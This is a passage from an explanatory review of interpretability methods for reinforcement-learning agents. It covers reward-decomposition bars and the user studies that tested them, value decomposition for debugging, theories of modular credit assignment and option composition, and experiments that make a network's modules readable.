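A chart like this is only as good as the values behind it. Learners that each assume control of the next move produce values that don't describe the agent's actual future, and Sarsa's values include random moves from training. Juozapaitis and colleagues use a rule that avoids both faults. In the next state, the agent finds the action a⁺ with the highest total value, and every component then learns from its own value for that same action:

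Q_c(s, a) moves towards r_c + γ Q_c(s′, a⁺)

If the agent stores its values in a table and gets enough experience, each component provably converges to the amount of its type of reward that the best overall policy will collect.

The bars were checked in Cliffworld, a small grid world where the correct values can be calculated exactly. The new rule and Sarsa both came close to those values. HRA, in which each head learns its own best policy, did not. Its agent stood directly below a treasure worth 15 points and walked into a wall until the episode ended. The bars explained this behavior by showing that the agent expected both the treasure and some gold from every action except stepping onto the treasure. As in Pac-Boy, the gold and treasure heads' values each assumed that their own head would choose the next move, and here a person could see the fault on a chart.

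### What 124 non-experts learned from the bars

Anderson and colleagues tested reward bars on 124 people, excluding computer science students and anyone who had taken an AI course. They built a simple strategy game in which the agent must attack an object in one of four quadrants of a map. The agent gains points for damaging or destroying enemies and loses points when it or its allies are harmed. It learned separate values for six reward types, such as "enemy fort destroyed" and "friendly fort damaged".

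One group saw only the game and the score. A second also saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the input that most affect a value. A third saw reward bars instead of the maps, and a fourth saw both. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted what the agent would attack and gave a reason. They then saw its move and any explanation their group received.

At the end, participants described in their own words how the agent made decisions. The researchers scored these descriptions to measure each person's mental model, which is their understanding of how the agent works. A description earned 25% for each of four basic ideas, with small additions for further insights and deductions for errors.

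| Comparison of mental-model scores | F statistic | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Bars and maps, against neither | 8.369 | 0.005 |
| Everyone with bars, against everyone without | 6.454 | 0.012 |
| Everyone with maps, against everyone without | 3.001 | 0.086 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the explanation had no effect. By the usual threshold of 0.05, bars helped and the evidence for maps was marginal. But the comparison for bars includes people who also had maps, and only the group with both explanations scored significantly higher than the group with neither. The study therefore gives stronger evidence for showing bars with maps than for showing bars alone.

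The prediction results were less encouraging. No group did best throughout, and no group improved over the 14 decisions. Four decisions were so easy that at least 75% of the people without an explanation predicted them correctly. On three others, people without an explanation did best and people with both kinds did worst, apparently because they tried to take everything into account. The group with both kinds also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

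When the agent's choice was counterintuitive, no group predicted it better than chance. In one such case, all the participants who saw only bars were wrong. The agent avoided a fight in which it would have lost too much health, and the bars did not show how much its own health mattered. In another, 77% of participants did not predict that the agent would attack an enemy fort instead of a tank that threatened an ally. About two thirds of those who did predict it had seen bars.

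This test was demanding because participants had to apply explanations of earlier decisions to a new one. It is also the kind of test that matters for transparency, and the bars had no clear benefit on it. They seem to have helped people describe what the agent was trying to do more than they helped people predict its next move.

### The fault that eight people noticed

Anderson and colleagues' agent had a fault that nobody could have found by watching it play. It never attacked an ally if it had any other choice, yet it predicted large penalties for harming allies even when the attack was on an enemy, as it did for many such attacks. These penalties came from the random moves that Sarsa had counted during training.

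Eight participants described this excessive fear, and all eight had seen reward bars. One wrote that the agent seemed afraid of a future map with four friendly forts, where it would be forced to do damage. The participant with the highest score, who had seen both explanations, noticed that the agent had come to put a positive value on its own destruction, because with low health it would have to attack allies to stay alive.

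About half the participants saw bars, so roughly one in eight of those who did reported the fault. The bars made the fault possible to find, but an engineer who knows that a penalty should be near zero has a better chance of finding it than a newcomer to the game.

### Judging what an agent cares about

Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, asked which of two rewards an agent prioritizes, a question closer to what the bars display. They trained four agents to drive on a simulated highway and three to play *Ms. Pac-Man*, each with different priorities. For example, the driver called "Fast and Furious" received a reward of 8 for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for keeping to the right-hand lane.

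Participants saw either short videos of an agent or still images with reward bars. Half the groups saw moments picked by HIGHLIGHTS, an algorithm that selects those where the choice of action matters most, and the other half saw a random sample. After exclusions, 127 people judged the drivers and 159 judged the *Ms. Pac-Man* agents.

Reward bars improved people's judgments in both games, with p-values between 0.014 and 0.018 for the highway game and below 0.001 for *Ms. Pac-Man*. Choosing important moments made a significant difference only in *Ms. Pac-Man*. The gains from bars were large in some of the harder cases. When people had to decide whether "Fast and Furious" preferred speed or changing lanes, 55% were right with bars at important moments and 44% with bars at random ones, compared with 26% and 18% with videos.

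Even 55% is modest, since participants had three answers to choose from, including that the agent was indifferent. For a *Ms. Pac-Man* agent that only slightly preferred eating blue ghosts to eating normal pills, no group exceeded 31%.

People's ratings did not follow their accuracy, so a designer who relied on satisfaction surveys would have missed most of the benefit of reward bars. On the highway, confidence and satisfaction were about the same with and without bars. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, the groups with bars gave higher ratings than the group that saw videos of random moments, but so did the group that saw videos of important moments, who were less accurate than people with bars.

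Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the task may have suited the bars too well. The bars are labeled with the rewards that participants had to rank, so the chart shows much of the answer. They also trained their agents with HRA, so the bars could mislead someone who wanted to know how many points the agent would earn.

### Adding the road not taken

Reward bars show the expected reward of an action but not what would happen if the agent took it. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) adds videos of an alternative action's outcome. Its method, COViz, forces the agent to take its second-best action once, then lets it follow its policy for seven steps. In the highway videos, a red car follows this alternative path alongside a green car that follows the agent's real one.

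In one study, each of 115 people used a single kind of explanation. In another, 49 people used all three kinds except the plain summary videos. Participants again had to say which rewards an agent preferred.

| Explanation | Correct, 115 people | Correct, 49 people |
|---|---|---|
| Summary videos | 31% | Not tested |
| COViz videos | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| COViz videos and reward bars | 64% | 63% |

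Combining reward bars with COViz was significantly better than using either alone, and the difference between the two on their own was not significant. In the smaller study, participants always saw the combination last, so practice may have helped. The larger study did not have this problem and gave almost the same result.

In both studies, people who saw only bars saw them just for the chosen action, while people who saw bars and videos had bars for both actions. Some of the improvement may therefore come from comparing two sets of bars, as Juozapaitis and colleagues had recommended, rather than from the videos. A group with both sets of bars and no video would have settled this.

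The combination helped participants most, but in the smaller study 53% ranked it last and one participant called it too confusing, while 57% ranked COViz first. Confidence and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the kinds of explanation.

The results also depended on which states people were shown. When Amitai and colleagues sampled states by how often the agent met them, people shown only bars or only videos did worse than chance in the less informative states, and only the combination remained useful. *xSRL* (2024) separates the value of the task from the value of risk and shows people the states where the risk value is highest.

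A reward can also be split by time. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, asked 100 people to identify the goals of four *Ms. Pac-Man* agents. One agent had learned to eat dots, one to eat energy pills and ghosts, one to survive and one to lose a life quickly. One explanation gave the reward the agent expected at each of the next 40 steps, in a chart and in words. People who used it were right 34.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Most of that advantage came from the agent that tried to lose a life, which people identified 50.5% of the time because its expected rewards were negative. The other three agents' rewards were all positive, and the chart did not show what earned them. People who used videos of the agent in similar situations were right 53.0% of the time.

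The results suggest that much of the value of ordinary reward bars comes from their labels. Towers and colleagues also found that people's accuracy did not correlate with their ratings of how well they understood an explanation or how easy they found the task. When the explanation was a written description of the agent's next action, people who felt more confident were right less often.

### A tool for the people who build agents

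Designers know which rewards they wrote and roughly what values to expect, so they can get more from the bars than newcomers. Juozapaitis and colleagues used the bars on Lunar Lander, a task in which an agent fires a spacecraft's engines to land it safely. Their agents landed well, but the minimal explanations showed that shaping rewards, small extra rewards that guide learning, governed most decisions. Near the ground, the agent chose its moves for low speed and closeness to the pad, and the penalty for crashing hardly mattered. With HRA, they noticed large positive values for rewards that could only be penalties, an error that would have been very hard to see in a single total. They traced it to the program that adjusts the network's weights, which produced small positive values early in training that later updates amplified.

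MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022) developed this use further in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They split the critic of soft actor-critic, an actor-critic method for continuous actions such as engine thrust. The simplest split version learned worse than the original, but with changes to how the parts share targets and updates, the split agent slightly outperformed the original overall on eight tasks.

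With continuous actions, an observer can't draw bars for every choice, so MacGlashan and colleagues measure each component's influence on the decision:

influence of component i = λ ‖ slope of Q − slope of Q without component i ‖

The slope is the direction and rate at which the value rises as the action changes, and λ is a step size. Since the values add up, the difference between the two slopes is the slope of component i's own value. A component whose value is 50 points for every action has a slope of zero and therefore no influence, however large that value is.

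In Lunar Lander, the agent's predictions matched its actual returns except for the landing reward, where the prediction went flat at the end of an episode. The simulator gives that reward many steps after touchdown, and the agent's observations don't change during the wait. When the researchers added an input for the time since the craft stopped moving, the prediction became much more accurate. The predicted value of crashing also sometimes rose above zero, even though crashing can only lose points. Forcing it to stay negative made the values easier to read but did not change how well the agent learned.

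The most instructive repair involved a two-legged robot on an obstacle course. Early in training, the penalty for falling had far more influence than the reward for moving forward, and the agent predicted almost no forward progress. MacGlashan and colleagues concluded that the penalty was keeping the robot still. They cut its weight to 0.01 and raised it gradually to 1 during training, and the robot moved forward sooner and learned faster. The repair altered the component they had identified as the cause, and the behaviour changed as their explanation implied, although they had to train a new agent to test it.

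These are demonstrations by the people who made the tools, on familiar tasks that the split agent eventually learned without any repair. A trial comparing engineers who see split values with engineers who don't would show how much time the method saves.

### Naming the rewards

To use reward bars, someone has to divide the reward into types that mean something to the reader. In Lunar Lander, these types were already separate terms in the program. If a game gives a reward only for winning, there is only one type of reward, so it can't be split this way.

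Language models can do some of this work. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that answers questions about a trained controller for water levels in four connected tanks. One language model reads the program that calculates the reward, identifies the meaningful parts of the reward and rewrites the program to return them separately. The system then simulates future steps to estimate how much each part will contribute and when, so the controller needs no retraining.

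The reward in this test was easy to divide because it was already a sum of two water-level errors and a small penalty for abrupt changes. The system matched 97.5% of test questions to the right kind of explanation when its instructions included a few examples. Kim and colleagues judged the explanations themselves instead of testing them with participants, so it is unclear whether the explanations would help operators understand the controller better.

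Most of the evidence from people comes from small games, with four targets to attack or five ways to steer a car. *Strategic Multi-Agent Learning for Interpretable Action Valuation of All Players in Football* (2026) applies split values to data from real football. It values players' actions by three components: shots, the end of possession and keeping the ball in the attacking third. The researchers set the weights by hand, and an analyst can adjust them afterwards to see how the ranking of actions changes. But the values describe what tends to follow an action, given how the teams played in the recorded matches. MacGlashan and colleagues similarly warn that, for their agents, new weights re-score the old policy and do not predict what an agent would do after training with them.

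Even accurate, well-named bars don't explain why the agent makes its predictions. A value of −40 for "friendly fort damaged" shows that the agent expects harm to a fort, but not which fort, or what on the map led to the prediction. Anderson and colleagues tried to provide this information with a separate set of saliency maps for each bar, but the people who had both explanations ran out of time most often.

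## When a module can be changed or reused without retraining the rest

Reward bars can show an engineer which part of an agent needs changing, but MacGlashan and colleagues still had to train a new walking robot after they changed one weight. Two theories give conditions under which an engineer could change or reuse one part of a learning agent without changing the rest. In *Modularity in Reinforcement Learning via Algorithmic Independence in Credit Assignment*, Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) ask when feedback can correct one decision without disturbing the others. In *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes*, Ringstrom and Schrater (2025) ask what an agent must know about its skills to combine them in new plans.

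### One bad ingredient

Chang and colleagues use a burrito business to introduce their problem. Colette heats the tortillas, Remy adds the meat and Alfredo wraps the burrito in foil. When contaminated meat makes customers ill, their angry reviews should change only what Remy does, because the business also sells quesadillas, which still need warm tortillas and good wrapping.

In an agent, each of these workers corresponds to one action and the function that scores it in every state. The score may be a Q-value or a probability, and a fixed rule picks an action from the scores. These functions are much smaller parts than the manager and worker of a hierarchical agent.

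The functions can change independently if two conditions hold. They must start out independent, which in practice means that they share no weights. The signals that update them must also be independent, given the recorded experience x and the functions f as they stood before the update:

I(δ₁, δ₂, …, δ_T | x, f) = 0

Here δ₁ is the update signal from the first step, and so on. I measures how much shorter a description of all the signals together could be than separate descriptions of each. Nobody can compute it in general, because it depends on the shortest possible program for each signal. Chang and colleagues therefore replace it with a test on a diagram of the learning algorithm, whose arrows run from each quantity to whatever the algorithm calculates from it. An algorithm fails if two update signals both depend on an intermediate quantity that is not part of x or f. A designer can apply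 this test before training.

### Which learning rules pass

Policy-gradient methods can't update one action's score independently of the others, because probabilities must add up to 1 and the algorithm therefore divides every score by a common total. Suppose a policy chooses meat with probability 0.6, tofu with 0.3 and beans with 0.1, and a burrito with meat gets a bad review. A basic policy-gradient update then changes the three scores in the proportions −0.4, +0.3 and +0.1. The scores for tofu and beans rise although nobody has tried either.

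Multi-step returns, one of Rainbow's two most valuable extensions, fail the test for another reason. The bad review becomes part of the return for heating, filling and wrapping, so all three updates depend on the same sum.

One-step Q-learning changes only the estimate for the action the agent took. Two steps could share only one intermediate quantity, the maximum over the next state's Q-values, and they share it when both lead to the same state. If an agent in the three-cell corridor walks from A to B, then to C and back to B, the steps from A and from C both use the best value in B. Chang and colleagues prove that one-step methods pass as long as this doesn't happen.

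| Method | Separate feedback | Separate weights |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient, including PPO | No | Only if the designer adds them |
| Multi-step returns | No | Depends on the network |
| DQN | Yes, if no state repeats | No |
| Q-learning or Sarsa with a table | Yes, if no state repeats | Yes |
| One-step learning with a network for each action | Yes, if no state repeats | Yes |

Chang and colleagues treat repeated states as special cases outside the theory. This is reasonable for a game whose state includes a clock, because no state can occur twice in one episode, but it is a serious restriction for a robot that returns to earlier states when it turns back in a corridor.

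Independent feedback also does not guarantee accurate blame. The review arrives after the burrito is wrapped, so a one-step learner would first lower its estimate for wrapping a burrito with meat in it. Its estimate for adding meat would fall only on a later burrito. The maximum then partly protects Colette, because once the agent has learned that tofu sells, the low value of meat no longer affects the value of a warm tortilla. Until then, she can get some of the blame. The theory guarantees independence only within a single update, and Chang and colleagues accept that the functions will become dependent on one another over many updates.

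The diagram test seems more meaningful than the formula behind it. An ordinary learning algorithm is a fixed program, and anyone who has x and f can run it to obtain every update signal. The signals then need almost no further description, so their mutual information, I, should be close to zero for every algorithm, including the policy-gradient methods that fail the test. The proof excludes this case by assuming that signals are independent only when the diagram shows that they are. The test is still a sensible check for shared calculations, but its link to information theory is weaker than the paper suggests.

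### Doors, keys and a faster repair

Chang and colleagues ran their experiments with the cloned Vickrey society (CVS), an algorithm that some of them had introduced in *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Each action has its own network, which bids for control in every state, so an auction replaces the arbitrator used in other modular agents. The highest bidder acts, and its profit is the reward plus the discounted top bid in the next state, minus the second-highest bid. Each network bids twice, so the second-highest bid comes from the same weights as the highest, and the winner's profit has the same form as the error in one-step Q-learning.

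The researchers compared CVS with PPO and with PPOF, a version of PPO that has a separate network for each action. PPOF meets the condition on weights at the start of training but not the condition on feedback, so including it helps separate the effects of the two conditions.

The main task works like a row of three rooms. In each room, the agent sees which room it is in and which key the room contains, and must pick the matching door. It earns a reward of 1 for opening the right door in the last room. After 10 million steps of training on the sequence A, B, C, the researchers changed one key so that, for instance, the right sequence became A, B, D. Other tasks used pairs of two-step sequences with one action in common. There were nine such changes, with ten runs for each.

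CVS learned the original tasks about as fast as the other two agents and adapted faster than both after every change. Its advantage was largest when the last of three decisions changed. PPO then needed 13.9 times as much experience as CVS, and PPOF needed 6.1 times as much. PPOF may have been slower because its scores for the first two decisions got worse after the change and had to recover, even though those decisions were still correct. CVS took about twice as long to process the same amount of experience, so its advantage in computing time would be roughly half as large.

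A test of forgetting gave a different result. The agents learned the sequence A, C, then B, D, and finally returned to A, C. CVS relearned the first task more than ten times as fast as PPO, but PPOF did about as well as CVS. Apparently, separate networks were enough to prevent forgetting here, and independent feedback added little. Chang and colleagues say that predicting when each matters will require further theory.

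The tested program also differs from the algorithm in the proof. All three agents ran on the same PPO code, so CVS trained its bidding networks with a policy-gradient method. An agent that chose the wrong door stayed in the same room, so states could repeat during learning, even though the best route never repeats one. A plain one-step Q-learner with a network for each action would have been a more direct test. The results fit the theory, but they come from very small tasks and don't show that independent feedback was the cause.

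Separate weights can also slow learning, as they did for the robot arm in CURIOUS. A designer who follows the criterion strictly gives up the benefits of shared weights and the faster credit assignment of multi-step returns.

Freezing a module is a simpler way to protect it. *MeMo* (2024) describes controllers whose pretrained modules stay fixed while a new top-level controller learns from scratch. Modules pretrained with added noise sped up learning significantly more than modules of the same design trained end to end without noise. Pretraining the modules by reinforcement learning instead of imitation gave no such benefit, even with a more stable form of noise. So dividing the network into modules was not enough to make the modules reusable.

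Better feedback for one module may not improve the agent as a whole either. In *Equal-information evaluation of credit assignment in modular financial reinforcement learning*, Chistiakov and Yanovich (2026) warn that such feedback can reduce a module's own error without adding useful information or improving financial results. They propose comparing versions of a trading agent that have the same information, and deciding in advance which overall results must not get worse. Chang and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring how quickly the agent relearned the whole task, but an engineer who checks only the repaired module would miss the lack of overall improvement.

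### Skills as forecasts

An agent that can repair a skill still needs to know what the skill will do before it can use it in a new plan. Ringstrom and Schrater represent each option by a forecast, which gives the probability that the option will succeed or fail at each place and time. A designer supplies two functions for each task. One, written g here, gives the probability that an action in a given state achieves the goal. The other, c, gives the probability that it breaks no constraint. The best possible chance of success from state x is then:

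κ(x) = max over a of [ g c + (1 − g) c Σ P(x′ | x, a) κ(x′) ]

The term g c is the chance of succeeding now. The rest is the chance that the agent neither succeeds nor breaks a constraint now, multiplied by its chance of succeeding later. P is the world model, and the sum runs over the possible next states x′. If several actions offer the same chance of success, the option takes the one that is fastest on average.

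The same calculation also produces the forecast, η(z, u | x), which is the probability that an option started in x will end in state z after u steps. The forecast separates successes from failures, and their probabilities add up to 1. Failures include broken constraints and dead ends, from which the agent can no longer reach the goal.

To forecast what happens if option 2 follows option 1, the agent adds up every way in which the first could hand over to the second:

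η₁₂(y, t | x) = Σ η₂(y, t − u | z) η₁(z, u | x)

The sum covers every state z and time u at which option 1 may end. Suppose an agent must fetch either of two keys and then take it to a door. One key is nearby and the other is farther away, on the wrong side of some pits:

| Option 1, "get a key" | Option 2, "go to the door" | Combined result |
|---|---|---|
| Near key after 3 steps: 0.6 | Door 4 steps later: 0.9 | Success after 7 steps: 0.54 |
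| Near key after 3 steps: 0.6 | Pit: 0.1 | Failure: 0.06 |
| Far key after 5 steps: 0.3 | Door 4 steps later: 0.5 | Success after 9 steps: 0.15 |
| Far key after 5 steps: 0.3 | Pit: 0.5 | Failure: 0.15 |
| Pit: 0.1 | Cannot begin | Failure: 0.10 |

The plan succeeds with probability 0.69. If the door locks after eight steps, only the first row counts and the probability falls to 0.54. The agent can calculate these probabilities without practising the two options together, but it needs to predict where the first option ends, because the second is much more reliable from the near key.

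The combined forecast has the same form as its parts, so the agent can treat the pair as a new option. In one of Ringstrom and Schrater's examples, a driver earns $1 by visiting two hotels and an airport in order, and needs $10 to enter a bar. To plan the ten rounds from three separate options, the agent has to search 3³⁰ sequences, about 206 trillion. With the full round added as a fourth option, it needs only ten choices and searches 4¹⁰ sequences, about a million.

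In *Compositional Planning Using Optimal Option Models*, Silver and Ciosek (2012) had already shown how to build models of options from models of other options. Ringstrom and Schrater's theory differs mainly in that it has no rewards and records success, failure and time separately.

### The argument against a reward total

Ringstrom and Schrater argue that maximising reward conflicts with composition, modularity and interpretability, because you cannot tell from a total which events produced it. Suppose the door in the example gives a reward of 10 and a pit gives −10. Ignoring discounting, the plan has an expected total of 6.9 − 3.1 = 3.8. A plan that reaches the door 38% of the time and otherwise stops safely has the same expected total but never ends in a pit. An agent also generally cannot add the values of two separately trained options to get the value of doing one after the other,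 because the second value depends on where the first option ends.

This is a good argument against relying on a single total, but a weaker one against reward itself. Reward bars would show the same plan as +6.9 for the door and −3.1 for pits, which distinguishes it from the safe plan. The formula for κ is also very close to an ordinary value function, with g c as the reward and (1 − g) c in place of the discount factor. Ringstrom and Schrater describe how to recover a similar forecast from a policy trained on rewards, though each policy needs a separate calculation.

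*A Contractive Feedback Semantics for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, 2026) shows that discounted, reward-based learning can also have a compositional theory, at least for evaluating policies. It treats a one-step decision process as an open component that a designer can connect to others in series or in parallel. However, an ordinary value does not record where and when a skill ends.

The forecasts can also separate risks that κ combines. An agent that compares plans only by their chance of success would choose the plan with a 31% risk of a pit over the safe plan, because 0.69 is more than 0.38. A person who reads the forecasts might choose the safe plan instead.

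### A honey badger's chances

Ringstrom and Schrater's main example of verification is a honey badger in a grid world. The simulated badger must bring honey and flowers to a friend beyond a mountain. It needs a key to the mountain door, and must take the key before the food because the smell of the food would wake the bear guarding the key. It must also avoid fire and reach a lake to drink before it dies of thirst. In a talk summarised in SensorimotorAI's *RL Debates 6* (2025), Ringstrom traced the interest in such problems to Stoffel, a real honey badger famous for escaping its enclosure.

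A planner that treated every combination of these facts as a separate state would soon have too many states. Just 100 places, 20 levels of hydration and three items that the badger either has or lacks would make 100 × 20 × 8 = 16,000. Ringstrom and Schrater prove that an agent can instead calculate the movement forecast over the 100 places, predict hydration from the number of steps, and combine the results. An engineer could then change how quickly the badger gets thirsty without recalculating how it walks to the lake.

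The proof requires that, on the way to its goal, the badger affects the other variables only as ordinary walking would. The movement option must therefore avoid every place where the badger would drink or pick something up, unless that place is its goal. If the badger walked more slowly when thirsty, the separate forecasts would no longer combine so simply.

The badger moves in the intended direction 95% of the time. The best sequence of options completes the task with probability 0.3 and breaks a constraint with probability 0.7. For each option, the researchers map where it succeeds and fails, including the chance of ending in the fire. They also show two rejected plans, one that leaves the items in a state from which the badger can never finish the task and one that always ends in death.

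The agent can reject the first of these plans without checking any routes. Ringstrom and Schrater prove that the chance of success in the full problem is never higher than the chance when only the list of items is considered. So if no order of collecting the remaining items works when the grid is ignored, no path through the grid will work either.

If a plan would fail 70% of the time, a person can see the risk before the badger sets out and find the step that causes it. This is a stronger prediction than a picture of Director's next goal, because it covers the whole plan and the ways it could fail. The numbers are still calculated within a world model that the researchers supplied, and the researchers did not test whether people could use the maps to predict or correct the badger's behaviour.

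The badger also has to fix its sequence of options in advance. The theory doesn't yet provide a way to find the best next option based on what has happened so far, so an agent that could change its plan might do better than 0.3. The proofs that searching over sequences finds a best plan either assume a world without chance or cover only tasks whose other variables don't change by themselves. Neither condition holds here, because the badger's movements are partly random and its hydration changes by itself. Even where the proofs apply, the number of sequences can grow exponentially.

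Without reward, an agent needs another source of goals. Ringstrom and Schrater suggest empowerment, an intrinsic motivation based on how reliably an agent's choices can bring about different future states. In their example, the key is valuable because it lets the badger reach more outcomes. The key mattered only near the door when they measured empowerment over a few single moves, but it mattered everywhere on the map when they measured it over whole options. A person could read this as a reason for fetching the key, although the designer may not have intended the agent to seek more control over the future.

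### When the agent has to learn its forecasts

All of this assumes that the forecasts are correct, because even exact rules for combining forecasts don't remove the errors in them. In the OaK proposal, an agent would learn models of its options from experience, and those models will contain errors. Suppose a plan needs ten options in a row, each of which succeeds 90% of the time. The plan's chance of success is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If the agent estimates 95% for each option, it will forecast about 60%. Searching over many sequences makes this worse, since the search favours sequences whose chances are overestimated.

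Forecasts are harder to keep up to date when options share a network. If "get a key" and "go to the door" use the same weights, practising one may change where the other ends, making its stored forecast out of date. Separate or frozen weights, which Chang and colleagues and *MeMo* use in different ways, would limit these unintended changes. After retraining one option, an engineer would have to recalculate its forecast and recheck the plans that include it, but could leave the other options alone.

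## Two 2025 experiments in making a network's parts readable

Giving each skill its own weights protects it from changes to the others, but someone has to decide which weights belong to which skill. Two experiments from 2025 differ in whether they identify each part's role after training or set it beforehand. Soligo and colleagues trained ordinary policy networks under a penalty that pushed groups of neurons apart, then worked out what each group did. Zakershahrak (2025), in *Interpretable by Design*, built a network with separate output modules, each meant to answer one kind of question about the agent's surroundings.

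### A penalty on long connections

Soligo and colleagues used small policy networks with two hidden layers of 32 neurons, trained by PPO. They gave every neuron a place on a flat map. Neighbouring layers lie a distance of 1 apart, and positions within a layer run from 0 to 1, so a connection can be anything from 1 (straight across) to √2, or about 1.41 (fully diagonal). Training then minimises the usual PPO loss plus a connection cost:

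cost = λ Σ log[ (d − 0.95) |w| + 1 ]

The sum covers every weight w in the policy network, d is the distance between the two neurons that w connects, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A straight connection with a weight of 1 adds 0.05λ to the penalty, and a fully diagonal one adds 0.38λ, about eight times as much. The logarithm also makes the penalty lower for a few large weights than for many small ones. Two diagonal weights of 1 add 0.76λ together, while a single diagonal weight of 2 adds 0.66λ. A standard penalty on the sum of the weights would be the same in both cases.

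The neurons' starting positions are arbitrary, so a useful connection may be long. To avoid losing such connections, the algorithm periodically takes the ten neurons in each layer with the largest total weights and tries swapping each with every other neuron in its layer. It keeps the swap that most reduces the penalty for long connections. Swapping changes only the neurons' positions, so the network computes the same thing as before, with a smaller penalty on its important connections.

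The penalty starts at zero and rises to full strength between 20% and 30% of the way through the main training run of 4 million frames. The researchers then delete very small weights and train for another 2 million frames without the penalty. This recovers some of the lost performance while keeping the deleted connections out of the network.

### Finding the modules

A person can see the modules in a drawing of a network this small, but drawings are open to interpretation and useless for large networks. Soligo and colleagues therefore adapted the Louvain algorithm, a standard method for finding communities, such as groups of friends, in any kind of network. It searches for groups whose members are more strongly connected to each other than chance would predict.

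It works poorly on neural networks. An input that feeds many neurons looks like the centre of a community, and a module that runs through several layers tends to be cut into pieces, because neurons in a neural network connect only to the layers next to them. The adapted version leaves the inputs out at first and later assigns each to the group it is most strongly connected to. It then merges neighbouring groups for as long as the sum of two scores keeps rising:

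- Isolation is the share of a module's total connection weight that stays inside the module, averaged over modules.
- Correlation alignment compares the grouping with a second one, based on which neurons are active together over 10,000 episodes. It is 1 if the two groupings are identical and about 0 if they agree no more than chance.

Alignment matters because densely connected neurons don't necessarily do the same job. Averaged over all penalty strengths, merging raised isolation from 0.72 to 0.89 and alignment from 0.31 to 0.65. Initially leaving out the inputs raised isolation slightly further but lowered alignment slightly. These gains are less impressive than they look, because the merging step directly maximises both scores. Better evidence has to come from changing the modules and observing how the agent behaves.

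### One module for each axis

The agents played three small Minigrid tasks. In the first, the agent had to reach the correct key out of two on a 4 × 4 grid. In the second, it had to reach a goal on a 4 × 4 grid while avoiding three moving obstacles. The third was a version of the second task on a 3 × 3 × 2 grid. The agent received the coordinates of each object relative to itself. It earned 1 for reaching the target and 0 otherwise, so its average return equals its success rate. An episode ended if the agent hit an obstacle, reached the wrong key or took 100 steps.

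As λ increased, the networks split into one module for each axis of movement. In the three-dimensional task, one module used the left–right coordinates to choose between left and right, and two others did the same for up–down and forward–backward. The split appeared first in the later layers, while the modules still shared inputs. With a strong penalty, the modules separated fully in the obstacle tasks. In the key task, both modules always kept the input that identified the correct key, which makes sense, since neither could steer without it.

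By the point where modules emerged, the penalty had lowered return by 11.4% and 12.5% in the two obstacle tasks but by only 0.8% in the key task. The networks also relied more and more on the goal's position and less on the obstacles' positions, so they were easier to read partly because they ignored information a careful agent would use. However, they had about 89% to 97% fewer parameters than networks trained without the penalty.

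A split by axis is also the easiest one for this method to find, because the inputs are already separate coordinates and each action moves along one axis. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025) found that, in very simple networks, dense connections within groups did not in general guarantee that the groups specialised. They specialised only when features of the environment were meaningfully separable, and more readily when resources were tight. Soligo and colleagues' grids have separable features, and their small, heavily penalised networks have tight resources.

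### Disabling and reversing a module

To find out what each module did, the researchers changed its weights in a trained network and recorded 10,000 episodes. They either disabled a module by setting all its parameters to −50 or reversed it by flipping the parameters' signs. If a module controls movement along an axis, disabling it should make moves along that axis rare, and reversing it should make the agent steer the wrong way.

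| Task and module | Moves along its axis, normally | Module disabled | Module reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D obstacles, forward–backward | 36% | 6% | 84% |
| 3D obstacles, left–right | 43% | 6% | 97% |
| 3D obstacles, up–down | 21% | 6% | 90% |
| Keys, strong penalty, up–down | 51% | 2% | 99% |
| Keys, strong penalty, left–right | 49% | 3% | 99% |
| Keys, weak penalty, up–down | 50% | 5% | 78% |
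| Keys, weak penalty, left–right | 50% | 28% | 18% |

The first five rows fit this interpretation very well. Reversing a module kept the agent moving along one axis almost all the time, usually without arriving anywhere. With a weak penalty, the left–right module was less clear-cut, since disabling it only roughly halved left and right moves, and reversing it reduced them instead of increasing them.

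Disabling a module is the weaker of the two tests, because each module includes the output neurons for its own moves, and large negative parameters could suppress those moves whatever the module had been computing. The effect on the other modules is more informative. Soligo and colleagues report that in the obstacle tasks the remaining moves did not fail more often, and conclude that the rest of the network can still make decisions. They also published an animation in which an agent without its left–right module still dodges obstacles by moving up and down.

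Their figures only partly support this. With the forward–backward module disabled in the three-dimensional task, between 2% and 3% of moves along the other two axes ended an episode in failure, compared with 8% to 9% before. But the success rate fell from 77% to 40%, so many more episodes failed. The failure rate per move fell mainly because episodes became about ten times as long, which added many moves that didn't end an episode. An agent that can't move forward will fail often even if its other modules work perfectly. A fairer test would have used episodes where the agent could reach the goal without the disabled axis.

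Soligo and colleagues call these interventions preliminary and suggest that, in more complex networks, changing the neurons' activity may work better than changing weights. They did not test whether people who knew the modules could predict the agent's moves.

The method also exposed a fault in *Pong*. The agent moves its paddle along only one axis, so the network formed a single module, but its few remaining connections included strong ones to the opponent's paddle. The opponent follows the ball, so the agent can use the position of the opponent's paddle in place of the ball's, but this stops working against an opponent that plays differently. Earlier work had already found this fault in other agents. Seeing it in the network led the researchers to remove the opponent's position from the inputs and train a new agent, which performed only slightly worse.

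### Heads that answer questions

Zakershahrak's Query-Conditioned Deterministic Inference Network (QDIN) treats choosing an action as one of several questions the network can answer. A user might ask a warehouse robot whether it can reach the loading dock within 20 steps. An ordinary agent can answer only by trying or by running a separate search, even if it has already learned the information needed to answer.

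QDIN takes the current state and a question as inputs. One part of the network processes the grid with three layers of image-processing filters, another encodes the type of question and its details, and an attention mechanism picks out the features of the state that bear on the question. The result goes to one of four heads:

- The reachability head marks every cell the agent could reach within a given number of steps.
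- The path head lists waypoints to a goal and estimates the distance.
- The comparison head gives the probability that one goal is preferable to another.
- The policy head gives a probability for each action.

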